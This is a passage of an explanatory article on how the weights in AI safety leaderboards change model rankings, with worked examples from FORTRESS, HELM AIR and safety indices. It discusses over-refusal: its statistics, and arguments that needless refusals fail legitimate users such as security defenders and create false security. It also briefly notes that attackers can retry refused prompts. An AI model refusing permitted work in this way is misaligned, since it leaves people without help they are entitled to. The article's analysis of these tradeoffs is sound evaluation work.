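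Artificial Analysis deliberately limits the first version to harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It leaves out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right answer is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, which depends heavily on context.

A "refusal-weighted" score can give refusal any weight above one half. Three different models win the FORTRESS comparison within that range, and close competitors can change places within a much smaller one. Suppose one leading model is two points better at refusing harmful requests and another is six points better at answering harmless ones. They tie when refusal counts for 6/(6 + 2), or 75 percent, of the score, so the second model leads at a weight of two thirds and the first leads at four fifths. Both scores are refusal-weighted, and it would be hard to argue that either weight is unreasonable.

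Open and closed models are also harder to compare because Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, without safety classifiers. The open-weight results fairly represent what a motivated attacker could do, since an attacker can leave the classifiers out. They are less useful to a company that plans to run an open-weight model behind its own filters, which would probably raise the refusal rate and lower the compliance rate by amounts that depend on the filter.

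### Arithmetic and harmonic means

A weighted average lets a model make up for a poor compliance rate with a high refusal rate, point for point. The harmonic mean makes this harder. For a refusal rate r and a compliance rate c, it is

H = 2rc / (r + c)

In a hypothetical example, Model R refuses 98 percent of harmful requests and answers 70 percent of harmless ones, while Model S refuses 85 percent and answers 82 percent.

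| | Refusal rate | Compliance rate | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model R | 98 | 70 | 84.0 | 81.7 |
| Model S | 85 | 82 | 83.5 | 83.5 |
| Refuses everything | 100 | 0 | 50.0 | 0 |

Model R wins on the arithmetic mean and Model S on the harmonic mean. The harmonic mean equals the arithmetic mean, A, minus a penalty for imbalance. Let d be half the gap between the two rates, so that the rates are A + d and A - d. Their product is A² - d², and their sum is 2A, which gives

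H = A - d²/A

For Model R, d is 14 and the penalty is 196/84, or 2.3 points. For Model S, d is 1.5 and the penalty is 0.03. Because the gap is squared, the penalty is tiny for a small imbalance but grows quickly as the imbalance widens.

The harmonic mean H in effect gives each model its own weights, with more weight on its weaker side. Differentiating H shows that a point of refusal is worth (c/r)² times as much as a point of compliance. For Model R this ratio is about one half, so it gains twice as much from answering more harmless requests as from refusing more harmful ones. DeepSeek-R1 has the opposite imbalance. Treating 100 minus each FORTRESS score as a rate gives it 21.95 for safety and 99.40 for compliance, so a point of safety is worth about 20 points of compliance. Its arithmetic mean is 60.7 and its harmonic mean is 36.0.

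HiveTrace, which ranks guardrails (filters that screen a model's inputs or outputs), uses the harmonic mean for this reason. It averages the share of safe content a guardrail passes and the share of harmful content it catches. It then takes a harmonic mean across related datasets, so that high scores on easy datasets cannot hide a failure on a hard one.

A harmonic mean can also have unequal weights, using the formula 1/(w/r + (1 - w)/c). With this formula, Model R passes Model S when refusal has a weight of 57 percent, compared with 48 percent for the arithmetic mean. At 70 percent, R leads under both, by 89.6 to 84.1 on the arithmetic mean and 87.5 to 84.1 on the harmonic. The choice of mean changes the order of these two models only for weights between 48 and 57 percent. It matters far more for a model that refuses everything, which at a refusal weight of 70 percent would get 70 on the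 arithmetic mean and 0 on the harmonic. On the same arithmetic mean, a model that refused 65 percent of harmful requests and answered 75 percent of harmless ones would get 68, two points less than the model that refuses everything.

### How much should refusal count?

The argument for favouring refusal is that a harmful answer can do far more damage than a needless refusal. A chemistry student who is needlessly refused loses a few minutes, but a working recipe for a nerve agent could kill many people. The argument is strongest for requests that nobody has a good reason to make, since refusing them doesn't affect legitimate users.

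Severity has to be set against frequency, though, and a little arithmetic makes the disagreement clearer. Let p be the share of requests that are harmful, L the average cost of complying with one, and b the average cost of refusing a harmless one. The expected cost per request is

p(1 - r)L + (1 - p)(1 - c)b

A model that minimises this cost also maximises a weighted arithmetic mean of r and c, in which the weight on refusal is

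w = pL / (pL + (1 - p)b)

If one request in a thousand is harmful and complying with it is a thousand times worse than refusing a harmless one, the two rates should get about equal weight. If complying is a million times worse, the rate of refusing harmful requests should get 99.9 percent of the weight. A ratio of a million is easy to defend for mass-casualty weapons but not for a phishing email. The formula also assumes that each additional failure of a given kind is as bad as the last, so it supports the arithmetic mean. A harmonic mean needs a different justification, such as a wish to keep useless models off the top of the table.

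The main argument for giving weight to users with legitimate needs is how common they are. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, argue that most people who ask an AI model for security help are defenders, and they count refusing a legitimate request as a failure. An administrator checking a hospital network for weaknesses may ask much the same question as a data thief. Refusing the administrator can leave the weakness open, so over-refusal may itself reduce safety. Knight and colleagues make a similar point about national security and add that broad refusals can mask underlying vulnerabilities and create a false sense of security.

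A refusal also prevents less harm if the person can get the answer elsewhere. Oathout and colleagues report that on 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse, the leading open-weight model produced violations 44 percent of the time, while every closed frontier model stayed under 16 percent. In FORTRESS, an attacker who could pick the most vulnerable of the 26 models for each prompt would reach a risk score of 89.0. Removing one cautious model from that attacker's list would probably change little. The FORTRESS questions are meant to count only help beyond what other sources easily provide, but they don't subtract what another AI model would have given. This objection applies more strongly to estimates of the harm from each request than to refusal as a policy. If every developer decided that refusing was pointless because others would comply, attackers would have more models to choose from.

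Attackers can also try again, whereas a legitimate user who is refused may give up. If a model refuses 98 percent of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who makes 50 attempts has a 64 percent chance of getting through at least once. The refusal rate per prompt therefore overstates the protection against persistent attackers, although real attempts are rarely independent and developers can ban accounts after repeated attempts.

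Each of these harms varies from user to user. *Measuring Refusal Quality Without Rewarding Blanket Refusals* points out that the correct response to the same prompt can differ between a consumer assistant and an internal research system, depending on who is asking and how much harm an error would do. A school that offers a chatbot to children could reasonably put 90 percent of the weight on refusal, and a security firm could put 40 percent. On the public FORTRESS prompts, those weights would lead the school to choose Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the firm to choose Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking.

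## How to check whether a ranking depends on its weights

Anyone who can see a leaderboard's component scores can work out how far its ranking depends on the weights, usually with nothing more than a spreadsheet. It makes sense to start with the quick checks, because they often settle most pairs of models:

1. Collect every model's score on every component, and recompute the composite to confirm which weights the publisher used.
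2. Look for dominance, where one model is ahead of another on at least one component and behind on none. No positive weights can reverse such a pair.
3. For the remaining pairs that matter, compute the switching weight, at which the two models change places.
4. Drop one component at a time and rank the models again.
5. Draw thousands of sets of weights at random and rank the models under each.
6. Report Kendall's tau between the new rankings and the published one, the largest number of places any model moves, and how often each model comes first.

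### Eight models and 28 pairs

HELM AIR, a Stanford leaderboard, ranks models by how often they refuse risky requests. Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024) built its test, *AIR-Bench 2024*, around 314 specific risks that appear in 8 government regulations and 16 company policies. The 5,694 prompts fall into four broad categories. One of them, System and Operational Risks, includes prompts that ask a model to decide whether somebody should get a loan.

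The Future of Life Institute recorded these scores on 3 November 2025 for one model from each of eight developers. Newer models have replaced most of those models, but the table is small enough to check by hand.

| Model | System and Operational | Content Safety | Societal | Legal and Rights | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
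| Qwen3 235B | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Grok 4 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.40 |

The published average is the plain mean of the four category scores, so each category has a stated weight of 25 percent, regardless of how many of the 314 risks it contains.

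Eight models form 28 pairs, and one model dominates the other in 23 of them. GPT-5 and Claude each dominate the other six models, so one of the two comes first under any positive weights. The order within the remaining five pairs depends on the weights: GPT-5 and Claude, Qwen3 and Gemini, Gemini and Llama, GLM and Grok, and R1 and Grok.

Dominance is an exact test, as Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2009) prove in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*. If a model scores at least as high as another on every component, no weighted sum can rank it lower. If it scores lower on even one component, it will rank lower once that component has nearly all the weight. Unlike the remaining checks, dominance doesn't depend on how the publisher scales the scores, because rescaling a component doesn't change the order of models on it.

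### The switching weight for first place

The rule used for the two FORTRESS scores also works with more components if all but one of them share the remaining weight equally. When the leader is ahead by a on that one component and behind by an average of b on the others, the switching weight is

w = b / (a + b)

GPT-5 is 0.17 ahead of Claude on System and Operational Risks. It is 0.05 behind on Content Safety, 0.02 behind on Societal Risks and level on Legal and Rights, an average deficit of 0.023 across those three categories. The switching weight is 0.023/(0.17 + 0.023), or 12 percent, so GPT-5 keeps first place until the weight on System and Operational Risks falls to about half its present 25 percent.

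Some buyers would have good reason to set the weight that low. A bank that wants help with loan applications, for example, might well count a refusal in this category as a fault.

The 12 percent figure assumes that the other three categories share the remaining weight equally. If all of that weight went to Content Safety, Claude would lead whenever System and Operational Risks had less than 23 percent. If it all went to Societal Risks, the threshold would be 11 percent. If it all went to Legal and Rights, Claude could never lead. Above 23 percent, GPT-5 is ahead no matter how the rest is divided. Quoting this range along with the 12 percent shows readers how much the threshold depends on the other weights.

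The threshold also depends on small gaps between scores published to two decimal places, so the unrounded scores could put it anywhere from about 7 to 17 percent. Standardising the scores raises it to 18 percent (18.5 before rounding down), because System and Operational Risks has the widest spread of the four and standardising shrinks GPT-5's large lead there. These thresholds are all below 25 percent, so equal weights favour GPT-5 on either scale.

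Correlations between categories would not have revealed that first place depended on the weights. System and Operational Risks and Content Safety have a correlation of 0.89 across the eight models. According to the agreement formula, moving a standardised composite of just those two categories from equal weights to 25/75 in favour of Content Safety should reverse about 4 percent of pairs, or about one of the 28. The change reverses exactly one pair, GPT-5 and Claude.

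### Dropping categories and sampling weights

Dropping System and Operational Risks puts Claude first, by 0.93 to 0.91, and doesn't change the order of the other six models. Dropping any other category doesn't change the ranking. This check is quick, but it misses reversals that happen only when a category has more weight than the check gives it. For example, Llama 4 Maverick overtakes Gemini 2.5 Pro when Content Safety has more than half the weight, but dropping one of the other categories raises Content Safety's share only to a third.

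Random weights cover the possible combinations more evenly. Every combination is equally likely if you draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each component, take minus its natural logarithm, and divide each result by the total. Dividing the random numbers by their total without taking logarithms produces too many sets of weights close to equal ones. In this table, that would put GPT-5 first in 79 percent of draws instead of 69 percent.

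The 69 percent needs no simulation. When the leader is ahead on only one component, the share of weightings that keep it ahead is a product with one factor for each component on which it trails:

0.17/(0.17 + 0.05) × 0.17/(0.17 + 0.02) = 0.69

The same formula works for all five open pairs because, in each pair, one model leads in only one category.

| Pair, leader first | Order reverses when | Share of all weightings that reverse it |
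|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | System and Operational is below 12% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick | Content Safety is above 50% | 14% |
| Qwen3 235B, Gemini 2.5 Pro | System and Operational is above 74% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, Grok 4 | System and Operational is above 84% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, Grok 4 | System and Operational is above 95% | 0.01% |

Across all weightings, Kendall's tau with the published ranking averages 0.97 and never falls below 0.79. The largest move is two places, by Grok 4, which rises from eighth to sixth only when System and Operational Risks has almost all the weight. GPT-5 comes first in 69 percent of weightings and Claude in 31 percent.

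Changing the weights barely affects this ranking except at the top, where most readers look first. A publisher who reported only the average tau would hide that exception.

### How far the weights can move before a pair reverses

Foster, McGillivray and Seth wanted a robustness figure for each comparison in a composite index. Their method starts from the published weights and lets them move a fraction r of the way towards giving any single component everything. At r = 0 only the published weights count, and at r = 1 every possible weighting does. The robustness of a pair, r*, is the largest r at which no allowed weighting reverses it:

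r* = lead under the published weights / (that lead + the trailing model's largest advantage on any component)

GPT-5 leads Claude by 0.025 before rounding. Claude's largest advantage in any category is 0.05, on Content Safety, so r* is 0.025/(0.025 + 0.05), or one third. The four categories start with equal weights, so GPT-5 stays ahead as long as each keeps at least a sixth of the total weight.

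Foster and colleagues applied the measure to the 2004 Human Development Index, which then averaged scores for health, education and income. Australia led Sweden by 0.006, and Ireland led Canada by the same margin. Australia was ahead on all three components, so no choice of weights could reverse its lead, and its r* was 1. Canada was 0.037 ahead of Ireland on health, so a small change in the weights could reverse Ireland's lead, which had an r* of only 0.14.

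Among all 177 countries in that index, 70 percent of pairs showed dominance, compared with 4 of the 45 pairs in the top ten. When the weights were restricted to r = 0.25, which keeps each component between 25 and 50 percent, 92 percent of all pairs and 21 of the 45 top-ten pairs were robust. The HELM AIR ranking is more robust, with dominance in 82 percent of its 28 pairs and all 28 robust at r = 0.25, but several of its eight models are far apart.

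Dominance becomes rarer as the number of components grows. Foster and colleagues compared three versions of an environmental index of 149 countries, all with the same overall scores. One country dominated the other in 47 percent of pairs when the index had two components, 4 percent when it had six, and 1.5 percent when it had ten. A publisher can therefore make a ranking look more robust by reporting fewer, broader categories, so an auditor should ask for the most detailed scores available.

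A later paper, *Composite Indices* (Foster, McGillivray and Seth, 2013), links the number of robust pairs to Kendall's tau and to how closely the components are associated. With two components, a pair shows dominance exactly when both components put it in the same order, so, ignoring ties, the share of such pairs is (1 + tau)/2. For the two-part environmental index, a share of 47 percent implies a tau of about -0.05, so the two halves rank countries almost independently.

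The value of r* reflects only the most damaging direction in which the weights could move. GPT-5's lead over Claude and Gemini's lead over Llama both have an r* of one third, but 31 percent of weightings reverse the first lead and only 14 percent reverse the second. Claude is ahead of GPT-5 on two categories, while Llama is ahead of Gemini on only one.

### Asking which weights would put each model first

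Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA) is an older version of the sampling approach, developed for group decisions in which people can't or won't state their weights. Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen (1998), in *SMAA*, turned the usual procedure round. Instead of choosing weights and reading off the winner, they asked which weights would make each option the winner. The method gives three results for each option:

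- the acceptability index, which measures how large a part of the possible weightings puts the option first;
- the central weight vector, which is the average of those weightings;
- the confidence factor, which is the probability that the option comes first under its central weights, given the uncertainty in the scores.

For HELM AIR the acceptability indices are the 69 and 31 percent found above. The central weights describe a typical supporter of each model:

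| | System and Operational | Content Safety | Societal | Legal and Rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights that favour GPT-5 | 33% | 19% | 22% | 25% |
| Weights that favour Claude | 6% | 38% | 31% | 25% |

This table is probably more useful to a buyer than the percentages. A buyer who thinks 6 percent is far too little weight for System and Operational Risks has a reason to choose GPT-5, even without deciding on exact weights.

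The original method covered only first place. *SMAA-2*, an extension from 2001, counts how often each option takes each rank, because a method that counts only wins can favour extreme options over good compromises. In the FORTRESS comparison of harmful answers and needless refusals, for example, OpenAI's o1 couldn't come first under any weighting, so its acceptability index would be zero, but at equal raw weights it beat four of the six models that could. *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (2026) describes the procedure for all ranks, which is to draw a set of weights, rank the options, repeat many times, and tabulate the results, with a row for each option and a column for each rank.

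*Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (Campello, Pelegrina and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to the Global AI Index, in which the news company Tortoise ranks 62 countries on seven criteria. The United States and China kept the top two places in every version of the ranking it tested. Britain, fourth in the published index, came seventh when the weights were random. Moving one percentage point of weight from the operating environment criterion to the infrastructure criterion made Canada and South Korea change places.

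They also proposed a new ranking, which places one country above another if it wins under more than half of the random weightings. They call it more robust because it differed from the randomly weighted rankings on a median of about 10 percent of pairs, compared with about 25 percent for the published index. That comparison favours their ranking because they built it from random weightings and then tested it against them. Tortoise deliberately gave research 26 percent of the weight and government strategy 4 percent. An index with deliberate priorities will always look fragile when compared with weights that ignore them, even if the priorities are right.

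### How the choice of range changes the verdict

Letting the weights take any value includes extreme cases, such as 97 percent on a single category. Seth and McGillivray (2018), in *Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness*, argue that such extremes defeat the purpose of an index with several components. Choosing a value of r amounts to saying how much confidence you have in the published weights, which they think is hard for anyone to do. They suggest agreeing on a minimum and a maximum weight for each component instead.

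An auditor needs to check only the corners of the allowed range, which are its most lopsided weightings. A composite score changes linearly with its weights, so a model that leads at every corner leads throughout the range, and the auditor doesn't need to sample the weightings in between. Suppose a panel agrees that each HELM AIR category should have between 10 and 40 percent. The corners are the six ways of giving two categories 40 percent and the other two 10 percent. Claude leads at the two corners where Content Safety has 40 percent and System and Operational Risks has 10. If the panel agrees on 20 to 30 percent instead, GPT-5 leads at all six corners and therefore throughout the range.

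The allowed range can change the verdict completely:

| Weights allowed | Share of weightings that put Claude first |
|---|---|
| Any | 31% |
| At least 5% on each category | 23% |
| At least 10% on each category | 11% |
| At least one sixth on each category | 0% |
| System and Operational counts at least as much as any other category | 0% |
| Content Safety counts most, then Societal, then Legal and Rights, then System and Operational | 93% |

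Each of these percentages is a share of a set of weights that somebody chose, not the probability that Claude is the safer model. A publisher could truthfully report 0, 31 or 93 percent from the same scores by choosing a different set, so an auditor should fix the range of weights before looking at the results and explain why it is reasonable.

The last two rows need only an order of importance, which people find easier to give than numbers. That order settles the choice for anyone who puts System and Operational Risks first, and nearly settles it for someone with the priorities in the last row. IMI PROTECT's *Stochastic Multi-criteria Acceptability Analysis (SMAA)*, from a European project on weighing the benefits and risks of medicines, takes a similar approach to the weight-loss drug rimonabant. It analyses the drug with no information about weights, then with ranges, then with an order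 of importance and finally with exact weights, to show how each affects the result.

Weights that must meet minimums or follow an order of importance take a little more care to sample than unrestricted weights. A simple method is to draw unrestricted weights and throw away those that break the rules. This works well for a few components but discards most draws when the rules are strict. Two free packages for the statistical language R handle the general case. The hitandrun package samples weights that satisfy these rules, and its companion, van Valkenhoef's smaa, calculates the acceptability figures.

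### Company grades

The same checks work on the Future of Life Institute's index of companies, whose overall score is the plain mean of six domain scores. The institute reported in the Winter 2025 edition that Anthropic had the best score in every domain. Anthropic therefore dominated all seven other companies and would have ranked first under any positive weights. The letter grades alone would have shown this less clearly, because Anthropic and OpenAI had the same letter in three domains.

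In the Summer 2026 edition, OpenAI led Risk Assessment and Anthropic led the other five domains, so in principle first place now depends on the weights. Both companies got a C+ for Risk Assessment, so the grades don't show the size of OpenAI's lead. However, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic an overall C+ for a score of 2.66, although a B- is worth 2.7, so it apparently rounds grades down. If it does the same for domains, a C+ covers scores from 2.3 to just under 2.7, and OpenAI's lead is less than 0.4.

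Anthropic's overall lead is 0.38, or 2.28 points summed over six domains. Its combined lead in the five domains other than Risk Assessment is 2.28 plus the points it loses in Risk Assessment. If OpenAI led Risk Assessment by the full 0.4, Anthropic's average lead in the other five would be 2.68/5, or 0.536. The switching weight would then be 0.536/(0.4 + 0.536), or 57 percent, and a smaller OpenAI lead would make it higher. So although Anthropic lost dominance, OpenAI would come first only if Risk Assessment, the one domain it wins, had more than half of the total weight.

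Letter grades can be misleading lower down the table. Z.ai scored 0.88 overall and xAI scored 0.65. Z.ai got a C- for Current Harms and xAI got an F. xAI did better on Risk Assessment (D- against F) and Safety Frameworks (D against D-), and the two got the same letters in the other three domains. Converting the letters to numbers puts Z.ai 1.7 ahead on Current Harms and xAI an average of 0.2 ahead across the other five domains. The switching weight is 0.2/(1.7 + 0.2), so xAI would pass Z.ai if the weight on Current Harms fell from 17 percent to below about 10 percent.

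The unrounded totals suggest that this is too generous to xAI. In those totals, Z.ai leads by an average of 0.23 points per domain, or 1.38 points over the six domains. If the letters are rounded down, Z.ai's C- is worth less than 2.0, so its lead on Current Harms must be less than 2.0 and xAI's combined lead in the other five domains less than 0.62. The switching weight is then at most 6 percent. If Z.ai's lead on Current Harms is less than 1.38, Z.ai is also ahead on the other five domains combined, and reducing the weight on Current Harms could not put xAI ahead.

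In Winter 2025, xAI's published score was 1.17 and Z.ai's was 1.12. Averaging their letter grades reverses the order, giving 0.88 for xAI and 0.95 for Z.ai. Anyone who recomputes the index from letter grades should first check that the published weights reproduce the published ranking, and should treat thresholds for close pairs as rough until the institute releases numerical domain scores.

### Telling weight effects from sampling error

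A ranking can also change because a different set of prompts would have produced different scores. More prompts reduce this kind of uncertainty but not disagreement about priorities, so it helps to measure the two separately. The simplest way is to make three runs:

- keep the scores fixed and vary the weights;
- keep the weights fixed and vary the scores, by drawing prompts at random from the test, with repeats allowed, until there are as many as before;
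- vary both together.

If two models often swap places in the first run but hardly ever in the second, their order depends on the weights. If they often swap places in the second run, the test is too small to separate them, even for people who agree on the weights.

The published scores are enough for a rough calculation for HELM AIR. A refusal rate p measured on n prompts has a standard error, or typical random error, of √(p(1 - p)/n). If we assume for simplicity that each category has a quarter of the 5,694 prompts, the standard error of the gap between the GPT-5 and Claude averages is about 0.5 percentage points. The gap is 2.5 points, almost five standard errors, so the lead looks very secure.

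The prompts are not independent. Zeng and colleagues started from 5 to 10 basic prompts for each risk and rewrote each one twice, once in an uncommon dialect and once to claim an authority's support. A model that refuses the original will often refuse both rewrites. Counting each basic prompt and its rewrites as one observation raises the standard error to 0.9 points and reduces the lead to slightly under three standard errors. That is still fairly strong evidence that GPT-5 is ahead under equal weights.

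The 12 percent switching weight is much less certain than the lead. It depends on GPT-5's deficits on Content Safety and Societal Risks, which are small and only about two standard errors from zero. Under the same assumptions, its 95 percent range runs from about 2 to 21 percent. A weight of 25 percent on System and Operational Risks is just outside that range, but a buyer who gives it 15 percent is inside and can't tell from the test with any confidence which of the two models suits them better.

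The confidence factors in acceptability analysis show the same thing. GPT-5 leads Claude by 4.2 points under its central weights, and sampling error is very unlikely to reverse that lead. Claude leads by only 1.4 points under its own central weights, which gives it a confidence factor of about 92 percent. Claude wins under fewer weightings than GPT-5 and tends to win by smaller margins.

An auditor can make better estimates because Zeng and colleagues publish every prompt, response and grade. When redrawing prompts, the auditor should keep each basic prompt together with its rewrites and use the same draw for both models. Two models often fail on the same prompts, and using the same draw accounts for this, so the estimate of the gap between them is usually more precise than the formula suggests.

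Redrawing prompts cannot detect errors in the grading. In the original study, GPT-4o judged whether each response was a refusal, and its agreement with human graders was 0.86 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If the judge tends to misread one developer's style of refusal, the scores of that developer's model will be off by a similar amount in every draw. Human graders are needed to check for this, and they should start with the categories that decide the close pairs. Here that is Content Safety, where a judging bias of five points would erase Claude's main advantage.

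## What reweighting has done to published AI rankings

In 2026, the teams behind several AI benchmarks recalculated their rankings under other weights, and most of the rankings barely changed. These benchmarks mostly test models' capabilities rather than their safety, and each team chose its own alternative weights.

### Four checks by benchmark authors

*FinTrace* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) graded 13 models on how well they use software tools to answer financial questions. The overall score is the plain mean of nine metrics, such as whether the model picked the right tools and whether its final answer was correct. Cao and colleagues dropped each metric in turn, gave groups of metrics equal weight in two ways, and replaced the mean with the median. None of these 12 variants reversed more than one of the 78 pairs of models, and the same three models were in the top three every time.

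*BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on the spreadsheets and slide decks that junior investment bankers produce. Bankers wrote about 150 pass-or-fail criteria for each task and gave each criterion 1, 3, 5 or 10 points according to its importance. Lau and colleagues tried three other point scales, including one that gave every criterion equal points, and then tripled the weight of each of six categories of criteria. The only models that changed places were Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, which had originally scored 53.6 and 53.2. That gap is smaller than the one or two points by which a model's score typically varied between runs.

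*NFTBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on managing digital ownership tokens for a user. Depending on the task, the model should carry out the request, stop because it is impossible, or ask the user a question. For example, if a user wants to lend a token to Bob for three days but someone else is already renting it, the model should ask before overwriting the rental. The top three models kept their places under two alternative weightings, but Claude Haiku 5.5 fell from fourth to sixth under one of them.

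Liu and Ren (2026), in *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing*, measured how far eight models switch from reporting expert opinion to giving their own view when a user invites it. Four new sets of weights and two other changes to the formula each produced a ranking with a Kendall's tau of at least 0.857 against the published one. Liu and Ren also quote a tau of 0.79, from ranking the models on one component alone. The other two components gave 0.64 and 0.21.

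| Benchmark | Models | Alternatives tried | Lowest tau | Pairs reversed, at most | Largest move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinTrace | 13 | 12 | 0.974 | 1 of 78 | 1 place |
| BankerToolBench | 9 | 9 | 0.944 | 1 of 36 | 1 place |
| NFTBench | 15 | 2 | 0.943 | 3 of 105 | 2 places |
| Epistemic stance, composites only | 8 | 6 | 0.857 | 2 of 28 | 1 place |

Some robustness checks resemble reweighting but do not test weights. *DashArena* (Wang and Deng, 2026) reports that its ranking of seven models and a human baseline is stable under three ways of turning pairwise preferences into scores. The preferences come from a judge model, which chooses the better of two data dashboards by considering analysis, interaction and visual clarity together. The judge model determines how much each of these counts, and none of the three methods changes that.

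### The weights that nobody varied

These rankings held partly because their component scores are correlated. In FinTrace, a judge model scores six of the nine metrics, and those six make up two thirds of the weight. Across the 13 models, the six metrics correlate at 0.86 on average. Some of that correlation may come from using the same judge for all six, but most of it probably reflects the wide range of models, from one with 9 billion parameters to Claude Opus 4.6.

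The checks also stayed fairly close to the published weights. Cao and colleagues never gave the other three FinTrace metrics, which are calculated automatically, more than half the total weight. Ranking the models on those three alone reverses 12 of the 78 pairs, for a tau of 0.69. Few people would want that ranking, since two of the three metrics reward efficiency, and the weakest model in the table gets a perfect score on both by hardly using any tools. But it shows that the tau of 0.974 reflects only modest changes to the weights.

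Tripling a category's weight in BankerToolBench is a weaker test of the ranking when the category is small to begin with. The category closest to safety is Risk and Compliance, which covers warnings, caveats and legal disclaimers. In a sample of 13 tasks that bankers graded by hand, it accounted for only 11 of 1,356 criteria. If it is that small across the whole benchmark, its share is still tiny after tripling. Claude Opus 4.6 leads the category but is fourth overall, so a bank that cared mainly about compliance might reasonably choose it even though it doesn't come first in any version of the ranking.

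The stance benchmark has a similar weakness. The component that gave a tau of 0.21 on its own measures how far an answer's meaning shifts between two phrasings of a question. Its stated weight is 30 percent, but its effective weight is only about 7 percent (leaving aside a small bonus for consistency) because the models' scores on it are so close together. Liu and Ren varied the stated weight between 20 and 40 percent, which could hardly have changed the ranking. Standardising all three components and weighting them equally would have been a harder test. The ranking passes that test reasonably well too, with two of the 28 pairs reversed when the consistency bonus is left out.

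NFTBench is the clearest case of a check that did not vary the most disputable weight. Only 13 of its 213 test tasks call for asking the user a question, but those tasks count for a third of the headline score. Wang and colleagues tried two alternative weightings, but both kept that share at a third and changed only how much constructed tasks count relative to tasks built on real contracts.

The obvious alternative is to count every task once, as many benchmarks do. Claude Haiku 5.5, with 177 successes, then falls from fourth place to tenth. Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash tie for second with 194 each, although their headline scores are 0.894 and 0.776. Of the 105 pairs of models, 12 reverse and two become ties, which gives a tau of 0.75 instead of 0.943.

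Wang and colleagues point out the tie themselves and have a good argument against a plain count. Under a plain count, an agent that never asked a question would lose at most 6 percent of its score, however much damage its guesses did. Still, the rank of a model in the middle of this table depends heavily on accepting that argument, and readers who see only the published check would not know this.

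### What is known about safety tests

The best-known study of correlations involving safety tests is *Safetywashing*, which Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues published in 2024. They combined results from several capability benchmarks into one score per model and compared it with the models' scores on safety benchmarks. Many of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability, so developers could present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, which is what the title refers to.

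Safety tests that all follow general capability also agree with one another. A leaderboard made of them would easily pass any reweighting check because it would mostly rank models by capability, whatever the weights. A high tau shows that the weights don't matter much, but it doesn't show whether the components measure safety.

Later work has found much weaker correlations among safety tests, including the negative one between refusal and over-refusal described earlier. Safety leaderboards should therefore be more sensitive to weights than the four benchmarks above, unless their organisers choose tests that overlap.

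No published study seems to have reweighted an AI safety leaderboard in this way, but anyone can run the same checks on published scores. The Risk Index standings of May 2026 include seven flagship models with a result on every test. The table below shows the results of dropping each test in turn, as Cao and colleagues did, and of tripling each test's weight in turn, as Lau and colleagues did. Tripling raises a test's weight from 17 to 38 percent.

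| Test | Pairs reversed when dropped | Pairs reversed when tripled |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Red Teaming | GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3; Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro | none |
| Virology | Grok 4.3 and GLM 5.1 | GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 |
| Miscalibration | none | none |
| MASK | GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3; GLM 5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.3 and GLM 5.1; Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| Machiavelli | none | none |
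| TextQuests Harm | none | GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 |

Six of the 12 reweightings change the order. The largest changes reverse two of the 21 model pairs, which gives a tau of 0.81. That is lower than the tau for any composite in the four published checks, although with so few models each reversal lowers tau by almost 0.1.

Reweighting reverses larger gaps on the Risk Index than in BankerToolBench. In BankerToolBench, the only models to change places were 0.4 points apart, while the best and worst models differed by almost 30 points. On the Risk Index, where the best and worst differ by about 35 points, Grok 4.3 and GLM 5.1 change places in two of the reweightings even though they are 7.4 points apart. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3, which are 4.8 points apart, change places in four. These models have different strengths. Grok is by far the least harmful in text adventures and among the best at withholding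 virology help, but it is one of the easiest to attack when it works as an agent.

Claude Opus 4.7, however, stays in first place in all 12 cases. If one test gained weight and the other five shared the rest equally, TextQuests Harm would need more than 52 percent of the weight to put Grok first, and any other test would need even more to displace Claude. On HELM AIR, by contrast, first place was in doubt and the lower places were almost fixed. So there is no general rule about which part of a safety ranking depends on its weights.

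The six Risk Index tests have an average correlation of about 0.34 across these seven models, well below the 0.86 for FinTrace's judged metrics. This is consistent with reweighting having a larger effect on the Risk Index. But seven models are too few to measure a correlation precisely, and the comparison isn't quite fair because the Risk Index covers one flagship model per company, while FinTrace includes much weaker models.

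### Changing the test setup

Rankings also change for reasons other than weighting. Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, gave 12 open-weight models the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions under 26 different setups. The questions came from four benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, which some researchers count as a safety test. The setups varied the order of the answer options, the wording of the prompt, and the method of reading the answer. One method takes the answer the model writes, and another takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability. Evaluators use both methods.

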